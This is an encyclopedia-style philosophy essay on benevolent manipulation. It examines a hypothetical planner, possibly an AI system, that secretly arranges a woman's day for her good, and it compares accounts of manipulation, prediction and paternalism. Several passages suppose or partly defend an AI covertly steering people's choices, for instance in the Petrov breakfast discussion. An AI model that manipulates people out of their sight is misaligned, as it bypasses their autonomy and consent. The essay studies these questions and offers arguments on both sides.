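# Benevolent manipulation: is a kind act still good if it works by secretly predicting and steering someone?

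## What is the case of the secretly arranged day?

Benevolent manipulation, which philosophers also call paternalistic manipulation, is manipulation meant to benefit the person being manipulated. One example is a woman who plays on her brother's guilt to get him to see a doctor. Some critics of public policy also accuse governments of it for designing pension forms so that employees stay enrolled out of inertia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers until recently seldom studied manipulation in its own right. It came up mainly in discussions of consent, above all in medicine, where many ethicists hold that a patient manipulated into agreeing to treatment has not validly consented. Philosophers began to study it separately because of disputes over public policy and, later, online platforms.

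Familiar cases are poor tests of what is wrong with manipulation because they involve several wrongs at once. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago lies to Othello, hates him and ruins him, and any one of these would be enough to condemn him. A more useful case is one in which a person steers someone without lies, ill will or harm.

### Mara's day

Mara takes the bus to her office job. A planner, which may be a person, an institution or an AI system, knows how she will respond to anything that happens to her. It wants her life to go well, and it can make small changes to her surroundings. One Tuesday it makes three changes.

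In the morning the planner delays Mara's bus by nine minutes. While she waits, a friend she fell out with two years ago arrives at the stop. The planner knows that Mara would never phone this friend but would talk to her if they were standing in the cold with nothing else to do. They talk and agree to have dinner. In the afternoon the planner moves Mara's last meeting earlier, because it knows that she will walk home if she leaves the office in daylight, and that the walk will do her good. It has also left a job notice in the entrance hall of her building, where she stops to look through her post. The notice is true, and the job is still open and would suit her. She reads it and applies.

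Nobody lies to Mara or threatens her. She makes each choice herself and could give sensible reasons for it. By the evening, her well-being (how well her life goes for her) is higher than it would have been if the planner had left the day alone. She is not aware of the planner's influence and could not easily become aware of it. The changes also affect other people, such as the passengers on a late bus or the others in a meeting. Suppose that the changes leave none of them worse off in any way that matters to them, so that only Mara could have a complaint.

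The planner chooses each change because of the reaction it foresees. If the bus had broken down by chance, Mara would have had the same conversation at the same stop, and nobody would wonder whether anyone had treated her badly. So anything troubling about the day must come from the planner's role in it, since the same events could have happened by luck.

The arranged day is an illustrative case that comes from no particular author, but there are similar cases. The closest is a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Free to Optimize*. An extremely powerful AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left to yourself, and gives you $250 so that you have at least a million. That AI adds to what your choices bring you, whereas Mara's planner works by steering the choices themselves. In Stuart Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, someone chooses a Soviet officer's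 breakfast to influence a decision he will make that day. In the film *Amélie*, the heroine secretly arranges the happiness of people around her.

### Five variants

Each of these variants changes one feature of the day and leaves the rest as it was, so far as that is possible.

- **The disclosed day.** Before Mara leaves home, the planner tells her what it is going to do and what it hopes will come of it.
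- **The agreed day.** Some months earlier Mara asked the planner to arrange a day like this for her, without telling her when or how. She does not know that this is the day.
- **The false message.** The bus runs on time. The planner sends Mara a message that it is nine minutes late, so she dawdles, misses it, and meets her friend while she waits for the next one.
- **The changed desire.** Mara has no wish to make up with her friend. Over several weeks the planner puts old songs and photographs in her way until she longs to, and then lets events take their course.
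- **The profitable day.** The company that advertised the job pays the planner a fee if Mara takes it. She gains exactly as much as before.

The variants let us compare verdicts. Someone who accepts the original day but objects to the false message has reason to think that deception is what makes the planner's act wrong. Anyone who objects equally to both must find some other fault, since the planner told Mara nothing false in the original. The comparisons are imperfect because changing one feature can change another. Once Mara knows that her friend will be at the stop, she may take a taxi, and a planner that discloses its plan must also predict how she will react to the disclosure.

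### The basic terms

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving her facts and reasons. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that, to avoid manipulation, the persuader must present them in a sufficiently fair and neutral way. The planner would be persuading Mara if it told her that her friend missed her and explained why a call would be welcome. Coercion uses force, or a threat so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the person to resist it. Mara's manager would be coercing her if he told her to apply for the new job or lose the one she has.

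Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Mara's sister would be manipulating her if she sulked for a week until Mara rang the friend. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, but it shouldn't include everything between persuasion and coercion. A candidate who dresses well for an interview gives the interviewer hardly any evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would be odd to call this manipulation.

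Paternalism is interfering with someone, or deciding for her, for her own good and without her agreement. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something if:

1. it interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy (her governing her own life by her own judgement and values);
2. X does it without Y's consent;
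3. X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

A doctor who conceals a diagnosis from a patient to spare him distress meets all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. Mara's planner acts for her good and without her consent, because Dworkin's consent condition covers people who are unaware of what someone is doing to them. Whether the planner interferes with her is less clear. In *Paternalism*, Grill (2012) finds two main accounts of interference among philosophers: restricting a person's choices, and substituting one's own judgement for hers. The planner removes an option when it delays the bus, and it relies on its own opinion of whether Mara should see her friend. But Grill points out that, on either account, someone interferes with a person only in matters that are properly hers to control. Mara has no authority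 over the bus timetable, though she does have authority over whom she talks to and exercises it at the stop. So one can think the arranged day wrong and still doubt that it is paternalism in Dworkin's sense.

A nudge is a non-coercive change in how options are presented, meant to lead people to better choices. The term comes from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, and the standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level. The job notice in the hall is close to a nudge, but the late bus doesn't fit this definition because the planner changes what Mara can do that morning, not just how her options are presented.

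An act is pro tanto wrong if it is wrong in one respect, so that there is always a reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh it. For example, breaking a promise to meet a friend is pro tanto wrong, but the need to drive an injured stranger to hospital can outweigh the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, he must not do it however many people will die, and few philosophers accept that. If it is pro tanto wrong, he may do it, but he should use an equally good method without manipulation if one is available. Manipulation might instead be only prima facie wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it which some circumstances cancel altogether. In those circumstances, the interrogator has no moral reason even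 to look for another method.

The difference matters for Mara, although no lives are at stake. If the planner's method is pro tanto wrong, the planner had a reason to try talking to her first, even though her day went well.

### Four questions inside the word "good"

People asked whether the planner did something good may be answering any of four different questions. Sunstein's *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to commentaries on his earlier essay, similarly distinguishes between what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might still be justified.

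The case stipulates that the outcome is good for Mara's well-being. That stipulation is safe if well-being consists of things such as friendship, health and suitable work. Some philosophers also count making one's own decisions as part of well-being, and they would want to know whether the planner took any decisions away from Mara before agreeing that she had gained overall.

Is the planner's act permissible, all things considered? A good result does not settle this. A thief who steals a traveller's ticket for a plane that then crashes has saved the traveller's life, but he still had no right to take the ticket.

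Whether the planner wrongs Mara is a separate question from whether the planner acts permissibly. To wrong someone is to give her a complaint of her own. The man who breaks his promise to drive the stranger to hospital acts permissibly, but many would say that he still owes his friend an apology. Now suppose the late bus had made a nurse miss the start of her shift. The planner might then have acted impermissibly, but for a reason that gives Mara no complaint.

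Whether the planner is kind is a question about motive and character. Dworkin mentions a physician who tells a woman that her husband died instantly in a car accident when his death was ghastly. Two people can agree that the physician spoke out of kindness and disagree about whether he should have told her the truth. In the profitable day, by contrast, the planner's motive comes under suspicion, though Mara benefits just as much.

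One can therefore consistently hold that the day was good for Mara, that the planner meant well and acted permissibly, and that Mara still has something to complain about. Much of the disagreement about cases like hers comes from people answering different questions.

### Two opposed first answers

Consequentialism judges acts only by their results, and its usual form tells an agent to choose the available act with the best consequences. If arranging the day does more good than anything else the planner could have done, the planner should arrange it, and the secrecy matters only through its effects. Mara might find out and stop trusting people, or the planner might grow careless with its power. Grill gives the corrupting effect of power as the standard objection to benevolent design of people's choices when the design does not interfere with them. Sunstein sets out a version of consequentialism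 based on people's welfare, in which the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb. The rule works well because people generally know their own interests best and manipulators often serve themselves. It can misfire when the manipulator is well informed and truly cares about the person, as the planner is and does here. But a consequentialist must compare the arranged day with all the planner's other options, not only with doing nothing. The planner could have told Mara about her friend and the job, and if that would have done as much good with less risk, a consequentialist should prefer it.

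On the opposing view, some ways of treating a person wrong her whatever the result. Philosophers call theories of this kind deontological, and the most influential comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Dworkin explains that someone who denies an adult the right to make her own decisions, however mistaken they are, treats her as a means to her own good. Sunstein's deontologist objects that manipulation is disrespectful, because the manipulator gives too little weight to the other person's capacity to assess and judge. A central question for this deontologist is whether that person consented. People can hold this view without taking the absolute position on the terrorist and the bomb. They can believe that the planner wrongs Mara and also that a large enough benefit would make the act permissible. But they cannot infer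 from her good day that she has no complaint. Kantians most readily condemn lies and force, and the planner used neither, so defenders of the view have to explain how a late bus, a rescheduled meeting and an accurate job notice could wrong the woman who benefited from them.

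## Does arranging someone's circumstances count as manipulation?

Before deciding whether the planner wrongs Mara, we can ask whether it manipulates her at all, which depends on how manipulation is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. These definitions are usually meant for cases where someone influences another person's mind by lying, flattering or frightening, whereas the planner mainly changes Mara's surroundings.

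### The policeman and the psychiatrist

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow described a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He convinces a policeman that he is about to kill himself, and the policeman takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the policeman's request. The malingerer gets his way with the policeman by deceiving him, and with the psychiatrist by putting her in a situation where the rules leave her no choice. Philosophers call the first psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation.

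Some philosophers doubt that the psychiatrist's case is manipulation. Claudia Mills applies the word only to certain cases in which someone alters the target's beliefs, desires or other inner states. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, prefers to call the psychiatrist's case "maneuvering", and compares it to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. But people commonly call it manipulation when a party redraws electoral boundaries in its own favour, which changes the circumstances in which people vote.

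It is also hard to separate changing someone's circumstances from influencing them directly. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. He changes only Othello's surroundings, yet he tricks him as surely as if he had lied. A man who threatens to end a friendship unless his friend does what he wants changes her options, since she can no longer refuse and keep the friendship, but he also seems to influence her feelings directly.

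In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill argues that whether changing someone's circumstances manipulates them depends on how they respond. In one example, a seller bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers keener. The seller changes only the smell of the house, but Barnhill thinks he manipulates the buyers, since a pleasant smell on one afternoon is a poor reason to buy a house. A baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window doesn't manipulate passers-by, because the smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie. Barnhill says that someone manipulates a situation when they change it so that the desired response becomes the right one. For example, a parent discussing a camping trip with a reluctant partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and their cheers give the partner a real reason to agree.

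The late bus is a clear case of situational influence. For nine minutes Mara can't leave by bus, and a friend she would never have phoned is standing next to her. She has more freedom than the psychiatrist because she can still call a taxi, or greet her friend and then look at her phone. Moving the meeting is situational too, and it adds the option of walking home in daylight.

The job notice is harder to classify. The planner put an object in Mara's hall, but the job was already open to her, so the notice changed only what she knew. In Mills's division, it counts as psychological, like Iago's handkerchief. Iago and the planner each left something for a particular person to find and draw a conclusion from, but only Othello's conclusion was false. Of the planner's three changes, the notice acts most directly on Mara's mind, yet it is probably the least objectionable. Classifying an influence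 as situational or psychological therefore doesn't settle whether the planner manipulated her.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. They call an influence hidden if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. The definition fits cases like that of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate because the patient would be less likely to agree if told of a 10% death rate. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the definition but explains its main attraction. Persuaders and coercers both act openly, since an argument or a threat works only if the target is aware of it. If manipulators always act in secret, secrecy is a simple way to distinguish them from both.

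By this definition, the planner manipulates Mara with all three changes. She sees the late bus, her friend and the notice, but she has no idea that anyone arranged them and no easy way to find out.

Alan Strudler's related test gives a more mixed result. He thinks someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes her behaviour only because she doesn't know about the chain. If Mara had known about the plan for the bus, she might have taken a taxi, so that part of the day may well depend on her ignorance. If she had known who left the notice, she might have felt uneasy, but the job would have suited her just as well and she would probably still have applied.

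The standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that people often manipulate each other openly. In Barnhill's example, a father thinks his daughter's holiday in Brazil costs too much. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator only has to hide his intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the purpose of the nagging.

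Klenk adds an argument that doesn't rest on examples of open manipulation. Susser and his co-authors require the manipulator to succeed in hiding the influence, so a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride has not manipulated him if the customer sees through it. Klenk thinks that whether the salesman acted manipulatively should depend on what the salesman did.

These objections show that manipulation need not be hidden. They don't show that the planner isn't manipulating Mara, because hidden influence might still be one kind of manipulation. Showing that would require examples of unnoticed influence that is innocent. Klenk mentions a patient who is unaware of what a nurse does while assisting at his operation. But the nurse isn't trying to hide anything from him, whereas the planner hides its part in Mara's day.

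### Trickery

The planner's defender can reply that Mara had an accurate picture of everything she was choosing between. This is a good defence if manipulation is a kind of trickery. For Mills, a manipulator offers reasons that he knows to be bad and disguises them as good ones. Noggle's version is broader, and covers desires and emotions as well as beliefs. He thinks that each has its own ideals:

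- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to their situation.
- Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should be appropriate, and should draw attention to what matters most.

Someone acts manipulatively when they try to make another person fall short of these ideals. In one of Noggle's examples, a man sulks because it is his friend's turn to choose the restaurant. He tells her nothing she doesn't know, but he wants her to give his preference more weight than she should.

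This account can explain why the same technique is manipulative in one case and innocent in another. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener feels as sad as the facts warrant, isn't manipulating the listener. But someone who states a true and useful fact may be manipulating people. Noggle imagines two rivals for a woman's affection at dinner with her. One mentions a new finding to the other, a chemist, who is grateful for the news and launches into the kind of monologue that always annoys her. So the truth of the job notice isn't enough to show that the planner didn't manipulate Mara. The planner must also have meant the notice to help her with a decision that mattered to her, and that was the planner's intention.

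On this account, the planner doesn't manipulate Mara on the original day. She correctly believes that the job is open, and she comes to want dinner with her friend after a conversation that gave her reason to want it.

The planner does manipulate Mara with the false message, because it gives her a false belief about the bus. Whether changing her desire is also manipulation depends on what she thinks. If she believes she has no reason to see her friend, songs and photographs that make her long to do so push her desires out of line with her own judgement. If she already thinks she ought to make up with her friend but can't bring herself to want to, the planner is doing something closer to what Noggle calls therapy.

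Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, borrows a contrasting case from the philosopher Carol Rovane. A prankster wants you to take your umbrella, and knows that you take it whenever your housemates take theirs. He removes their umbrellas from the stand. You notice that the umbrellas are gone, infer that your housemates have taken them, and take yours. Like the planner, he says nothing and only rearranges your surroundings, but his plan works by giving you a false belief.

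Mara may also falsely believe that the bus was late by chance. Klenk argues that hiding one's aims or methods is deception in a broad sense, even when the target has no thoughts about them at all. But Mara talks to her friend because her friend is there, not because she thinks the delay was an accident. Unlike the prankster, who relies on your believing something false, the planner relies on Mara not knowing that the delay was arranged.

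### The sincere helper

People disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so Noggle has to say whose ideals count, and he chooses the influencer's. He compares manipulation to lying, which means asserting what you believe is false, even if it is actually true. By the same reasoning, a racist who stirs up fears he sincerely considers justified isn't acting manipulatively, though Noggle thinks his racism may make what he does worse than manipulation.

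On Noggle's account, someone can manipulate a person while sincerely believing that the influence is good for her, because he can believe that the result would be good for her and still know that he is using bad means to bring it about. The woman who plays on her brother's guilt to get him to a doctor may know that he has nothing to feel guilty about. If so, she is trying to make him feel an emotion that she considers inappropriate, and she manipulates him however much she loves him. She would not be manipulating him only if she thought he deserved to feel guilty.

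Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks that even this excuses too many people. He describes a racist school principal who talks down to a pupil to make her afraid of his own group, and who sincerely believes this fear is ideal for her. Another character, Egon, believes that other people's minds are in an ideal state whenever they serve him. If we apply Egon's standards, he can never manipulate anyone for his own benefit, but he counts as a manipulator when he weakens and treats someone honestly, because he is leading that person away from what he takes to be her ideal state.

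Jason Hanna avoids these results by using an objective standard for what the target should believe and feel. Werner objects that a person could then count as manipulating a friend by moving her towards an attitude that both of them, after careful thought, consider right. He finds accounts that combine several standards more promising, though more complicated.

This dispute matters a great deal for human helpers, who are often wrong about each other, but it hardly affects the planner, because the planner is right about what is good for Mara. Werner also cites Marcia Baron, who thinks that manipulativeness involves arrogance. On her view, the manipulator supposes that other people's decisions are his to make, and a paternalistic one also presumes to know their needs better than they do. The planner may know Mara's needs better than she does on this Tuesday, but that doesn't make her decisions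 the planner's to make.

### "Typically not in her self-interest"

Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account and adds a condition about self-interest. In her 2014 definition, manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of ideals "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways likely to be against her interest in the circumstances.

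Barnhill's earlier draft shows why the condition takes this odd form. An adviser persuades a president to invade a country by telling him it will get him re-elected. The president falls short of several ideals, since nobody should start a war to keep his job. But the adviser has only told him what is in his interest, and Barnhill doesn't consider that manipulation.

Barnhill denies that manipulators always get people to act against their own interests. In Barnhill's example, a nurse flirts with a stubborn heart patient until he takes his medicine. He benefits, but she has still manipulated him. So Barnhill's condition concerns the way in which someone falls short, and whether falling short in that way is usually bad for people. Patients who take whatever a charming person offers them will not usually benefit, even though this one did.

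Barnhill's definition allows for benevolent manipulation, but only as a marginal case, where a kind of influence that usually works against people's interests happens to help. Under this definition, someone who appeals to a motive that generally serves people well, and is likely to serve the target well this time, is not a manipulator, even if the target reasons poorly.

The planner's methods look harmless by this test, since people generally benefit from meeting old friends, walking home and reading about suitable jobs. A critic could instead describe the methods as letting an unseen stranger time one's encounters, which might usually leave people worse off. But the self-interest clause applies only to someone who has fallen short of an ideal, and it is hard to find one that Mara fell short of.

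### Pressure and mistakes

Accounts that define manipulation as trickery have trouble with blunt tactics. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a husband who threatens to hurt himself if his wife doesn't eat the food he has cooked. She may have no false beliefs, and her alarm may be reasonable, but he is plainly manipulating her.

Cases like this support the view that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in 1986. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs the drug but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Iago is a counterexample to this view, because he can deceive Othello without putting any pressure on him. For this reason, most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

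The planner does not penalise Mara for anything she decides. The closest thing to pressure is the awkwardness of standing in silence beside someone she used to be close to, which the planner may be counting on. But that awkwardness comes from the two women's history, and Mara could end it by walking away.

In 2025 Noggle argued that all manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, works by inducing mistakes. Someone who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while someone who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgement (an akratic choice).

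Pressure may not always work this way. A father who buys his nagging teenager a phone may reasonably judge that some peace at home is worth the money. In any case, Mara makes no identifiable mistake. If she was wrong never to ring her friend, the planner helped her correct that.

### Responding to reasons

Another group of definitions concerns the reasons people have for what they do. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In his best example, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses and loses her chance. He tells her nothing false, and she knows what he is trying to do, so neither deception nor secrecy explains why this is manipulation.

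In Massimo Renzo's more specific 2025 account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her own reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such accounts are hard to assess without knowing which reasons they cover. A person's moral reasons can differ from her self-interested ones, and the reasons she is aware of can differ from those she really has.

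On most of these readings, Renzo's account implies that the planner does not manipulate Mara. She has good reason to see her friend and to apply for the job. She agrees to dinner because of how the conversation goes, which is a good reason to end a quarrel, even though she first speaks to her friend only because she is cold and bored.

Gorin's definition is harder to apply. A nine-minute delay is no reason to forgive anyone, and the planner chose it because it would work. But the planner would not have delayed the bus if Mara had no good reason to see her friend. So it tracked her reasons, but on her behalf and without showing them to her.

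Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method reveals to her any reasons she has for it. Klenk's manipulator doesn't have to want to mislead anyone, so the definition also interests people who study software that influences its users without having intentions.

Klenk's closest case to Mara's is that of a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils will take more of it. The manager wants the pupils to eat well, and they have good reason to. Klenk still thinks the manager manipulates them, because he chose the layout for its effect on what they eat, whether or not it helped them see why they should eat well.

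By this definition the planner manipulates Mara with the bus and the meeting, since it picked both changes for their results. She learns about the job from the notice, and so has reasons to apply. But Klenk would ask whether the planner chose the notice to give her those reasons, which the case leaves open. If it would just as readily have used a catchy tune that sent her to the company's door, it was careless about her reasons here too.

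Klenk contrasts his view with that of Sunstein, who holds that an act is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. The notice is less manipulative than the late bus by this test because Mara has to read the notice and think about it. The late bus does, however, lead to a conversation in which she may reflect a good deal.

The main difficulty with Klenk's definition is that it covers so much. A job candidate in a good suit probably doesn't care whether his clothes reveal any reason to hire him, so he seems to count as a manipulator. Klenk can accept this because he uses "manipulator" in a morally neutral sense. He suspects that parents who manipulate young children are often doing nothing wrong.

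### A concept without sharp edges

Shlomo Cohen, who does not think that manipulation is typically bad, argued in 2025 that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define it. He thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. Several features can make this picture fit better, but none is essential. The influencer may intend to operate the person this way, get into her head, exploit her psychological vulnerabilities or conceal what he is doing. The influence may also have effects she doesn't want, or depart from what people would expect in the situation.

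Mara's case has only some of these features, so by Cohen's standard it falls somewhere between clear manipulation and clear innocence. The planner acts on predictions of her responses, conceals what it is doing and does something nobody would expect on an ordinary Tuesday morning. But it does not obviously exploit a vulnerability, and she is pleased with the results. It is debatable whether the planner gets into her head, since it knows her mind thoroughly but mostly acts on things outside it.

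Cohen's view doesn't give a yes or no answer, but it explains why each definition works well for its supporters' preferred examples and fails on other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill herself suggested in 2022 that in much of applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and asking whether that feature is objectionable.

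### The verdicts compared

| Definition of manipulation | Does the planner manipulate Mara? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, with all three changes | She couldn't easily discover the planner's role |
| Trickery | No | It gives her no bad reasons or inappropriate feelings |
| Trickery with the self-interest clause | No | She falls short of no ideal |
| Pressure | No | She pays no penalty for choosing otherwise |
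| Induced mistake | No | Her choices are sound |
| Interference with responding to reasons | Probably not; the bus is doubtful | She acts for good reasons, but the delay isn't one of them |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes for the bus and the meeting; the notice depends | The planner chose them because they would work |
| Cluster of features | To some degree | Concealment and prediction, but no obvious exploitation |

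The verdicts differ because the planner hides its design from Mara but doesn't use a false belief to move her. People who conceal their influence usually do so to mislead someone, so in ordinary cases it makes little difference whether we look for concealment or for error. In Mara's case, philosophers who look for a fault in her beliefs, feelings or choices find none, while those who look at how the planner treats her find that it hid its plan from her and chose its methods for their effect.

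## Does predicting a person's choices make influencing them worse?

The planner could choose its changes for their effect on Mara only because it could predict her choices. Many people dislike the thought of being so predictable, but they may object to the prediction itself or to how the planner uses it.

### Petrov's breakfast

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw early warning satellites report the launch of five nuclear missiles towards his country. He disobeyed orders and did not pass the report on. Soviet policy was to launch on warning of an attack, so passing it on could easily have led to nuclear war. Armstrong, who developed the idea with Rebecca Gorman, asks in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* whether Petrov decides freely in each of six scenarios:

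1. Everything happens as it did in 1983.
2. The incident is still going on, and Petrov has not yet decided.
3. The incident is over, but we don't know what he decided.
4. We know that he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge.
5. Someone deliberately gave him the porridge in order to determine his decision.
6. A man with a gun forced him not to pass on the report.

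Armstrong thinks Petrov's freedom can't depend on what other people know about his decision, or on whether the decision is in the past or the future. If that's right, predicting the decision perfectly would not by itself make Petrov any less free.

Most people seem to worry more about manipulation than prediction. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, gave participants stories in which neuroscientists could predict every decision a person would make from earlier brain activity. Most participants did not see this as a threat to free will unless the story also made them worry that someone might manipulate the person. A survey can't settle what freedom is, and some participants may not have fully accepted that the predictions were perfect.

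Learning about the porridge is more disturbing, because his breakfast affected a decision about nuclear war without being one of his reasons for it. But the porridge had that effect whether or not anyone knew. If someone picks the porridge for its effect, Petrov still eats the same meal, thinks the same thoughts and makes the same decision, and the only difference is why he got porridge. If eggs, not porridge, would have kept him silent, a cook who had run out of eggs would still have served porridge, but a cook who wanted him silent would have switched to eggs. Armstrong calls the second cook's act manipulation and the gunman's act coercion.

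Mara's planner is like the scheming cook. If Mara were someone who looked at her phone to avoid talking when a bus was late, the planner would not have delayed the bus and would have looked for another way to bring the two friends together.

Another cook might know what porridge will do to Petrov but serve it only because it is on the menu. Armstrong does not think this cook manipulates Petrov, and he suggests that an AI system should be similarly indifferent to its influence on people's decisions. One reader of his post objected that knowledge matters more than Armstrong allows. In the reader's example, someone who gives a child a gun that looks like a water pistol but fires a chemical round is responsible for the deaths that follow, even though the child freely pulls the trigger.

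The reader is right that foresight brings responsibility. A cook who knows that porridge will make Petrov report the missiles can't excuse himself by saying that he only served breakfast. But he can be responsible for a result he foresees without steering anyone towards it. The planner is partly responsible for Mara's day even if it does nothing, because it knows that she and her friend will then stay estranged.

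Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives more weight to what a forecaster knows. He discusses a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. The man deceives them, but Todd doubts that he manipulates them. He suspects this is because the trick relies on people's general readiness to trust directions, not on special knowledge of these travellers. Wearing cologne on a date may be innocent for a similar reason. By this standard the planner looks more like a manipulator than any human could, since nobody else knows Mara in such detail.

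However, people also use special knowledge to be considerate. A friend who knows that Mara panics on the telephone might wait to give her bad news in person. The friend predicts her reaction and acts on the prediction, but few people would call that manipulation. So using special knowledge can't be enough to make an influence objectionable.

### Somebody has to serve breakfast

The planner's defender can argue that influencing Mara was unavoidable. Armstrong points out that somebody has to decide what Petrov eats. An AI butler must either feed him or let him go hungry, and either will affect him. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a bus company has to choose a timetable. A doctor who gives a patient both the survival rate and the death rate for an operation still has to mention one first. On this view, if some influence is inevitable, choosing it deliberately can't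 be manipulative.

The fact that accidental influences affect all of us doesn't by itself give anyone permission to use such influences deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the case of Jones, who is going to a job interview on a train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, to make the rival late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for bumping his rival out on purpose.

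This answer defeats the argument from inevitability, but Jones's shove is also wrong because he uses force, harms his rival and acts for his own advantage. Suppose instead that Jones knows the job would make his rival miserable and that a better employer is waiting on the platform, so he shoves his rival out for the rival's own good. The crowd is still no excuse, but Jones could now appeal to the benefit. Most people would probably still object, if only because he used force.

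Now suppose the train brakes suddenly and Jones has to lean one way or the other. He leans so that a tired passenger ends up next to an empty seat. It's hard to see what she could complain about, even though he chose the direction for its effect on her. So the train case shows that deliberate influence isn't justified just because some influence is inevitable, but it doesn't show that it is wrong to influence someone deliberately when the influence is gentle and kind.

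The argument from inevitability also fits some of the planner's changes better than others. Mara's meeting had to take place at some time, but it was already scheduled. The bus already had a timetable that nobody needed to deviate from, and nobody had to leave a job notice in her hall. The argument would be stronger if the planner had been writing the first timetable for a new route, because any choice would have affected whom Mara met.

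Even when someone has to choose, it may be unclear what a neutral choice would be. If the butler knows that porridge will prevent a nuclear war and eggs will start one, tossing a coin between them would be reckless. One of Armstrong's readers thought that a well-designed AI should deliberately serve the porridge. Armstrong agreed that saving the world is a clear case for manipulation, but said that he and some other people still value a degree of non-manipulation. The benefit in that case is so large that we can't infer much from it about whether the planner may arrange for Mara to walk home.

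Some people defend nudges by a related argument, that a nudge merely replaces one influence on a choice with another of the same kind. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of nudging works for neurointerventions too*, argues that if this shows typical nudges are harmless, it shows the same of a neurochemical intervention that seems clearly wrong. He considers two ways to avoid this conclusion and thinks both fail. Petrov's breakfast suggests why they might. Any meal affects his body chemistry, so a cook who drugged the porridge could claim to be replacing one chemical influence with another. Someone who finds the drug unacceptable can't defend the planner just by saying that something was bound to influence Mara.

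### Two ways to give someone a million dollars

Whether prediction makes the planner's influence worse may depend on how much it leaves for Mara to decide. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that predicts a person will earn $999,750 and adds $250 to bring her up to a million. On one view she made 99.975% of the money herself, while on the other her efforts made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million if she had done nothing.

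Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she earns. Suppose that Mara is the person they are helping:

| Mara earns | Gift from the top-up helper | Total with the top-up helper | Total with the flat-gift helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

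An outcome counterfactually depends on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. The top-up helper leaves Mara with the same total however much she earns, while the flat-gift helper leaves her total dependent on what she does, because each dollar she earns adds a dollar to it. The flat-gift helper therefore interferes less, even when it gives more. If she earns $999,750, for example, it gives her $999,750 more than the top-up helper does.

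One could object that the table misdescribes the top-up helper, which gives Mara $250 and leaves. If she then stopped working, she would have only $250, so her total does depend on her work. This is right if we keep the gift the same when we imagine her being lazy, since her laziness then costs her almost a million dollars. But if we suppose that the helper would have foreseen her laziness, her laziness costs her nothing.

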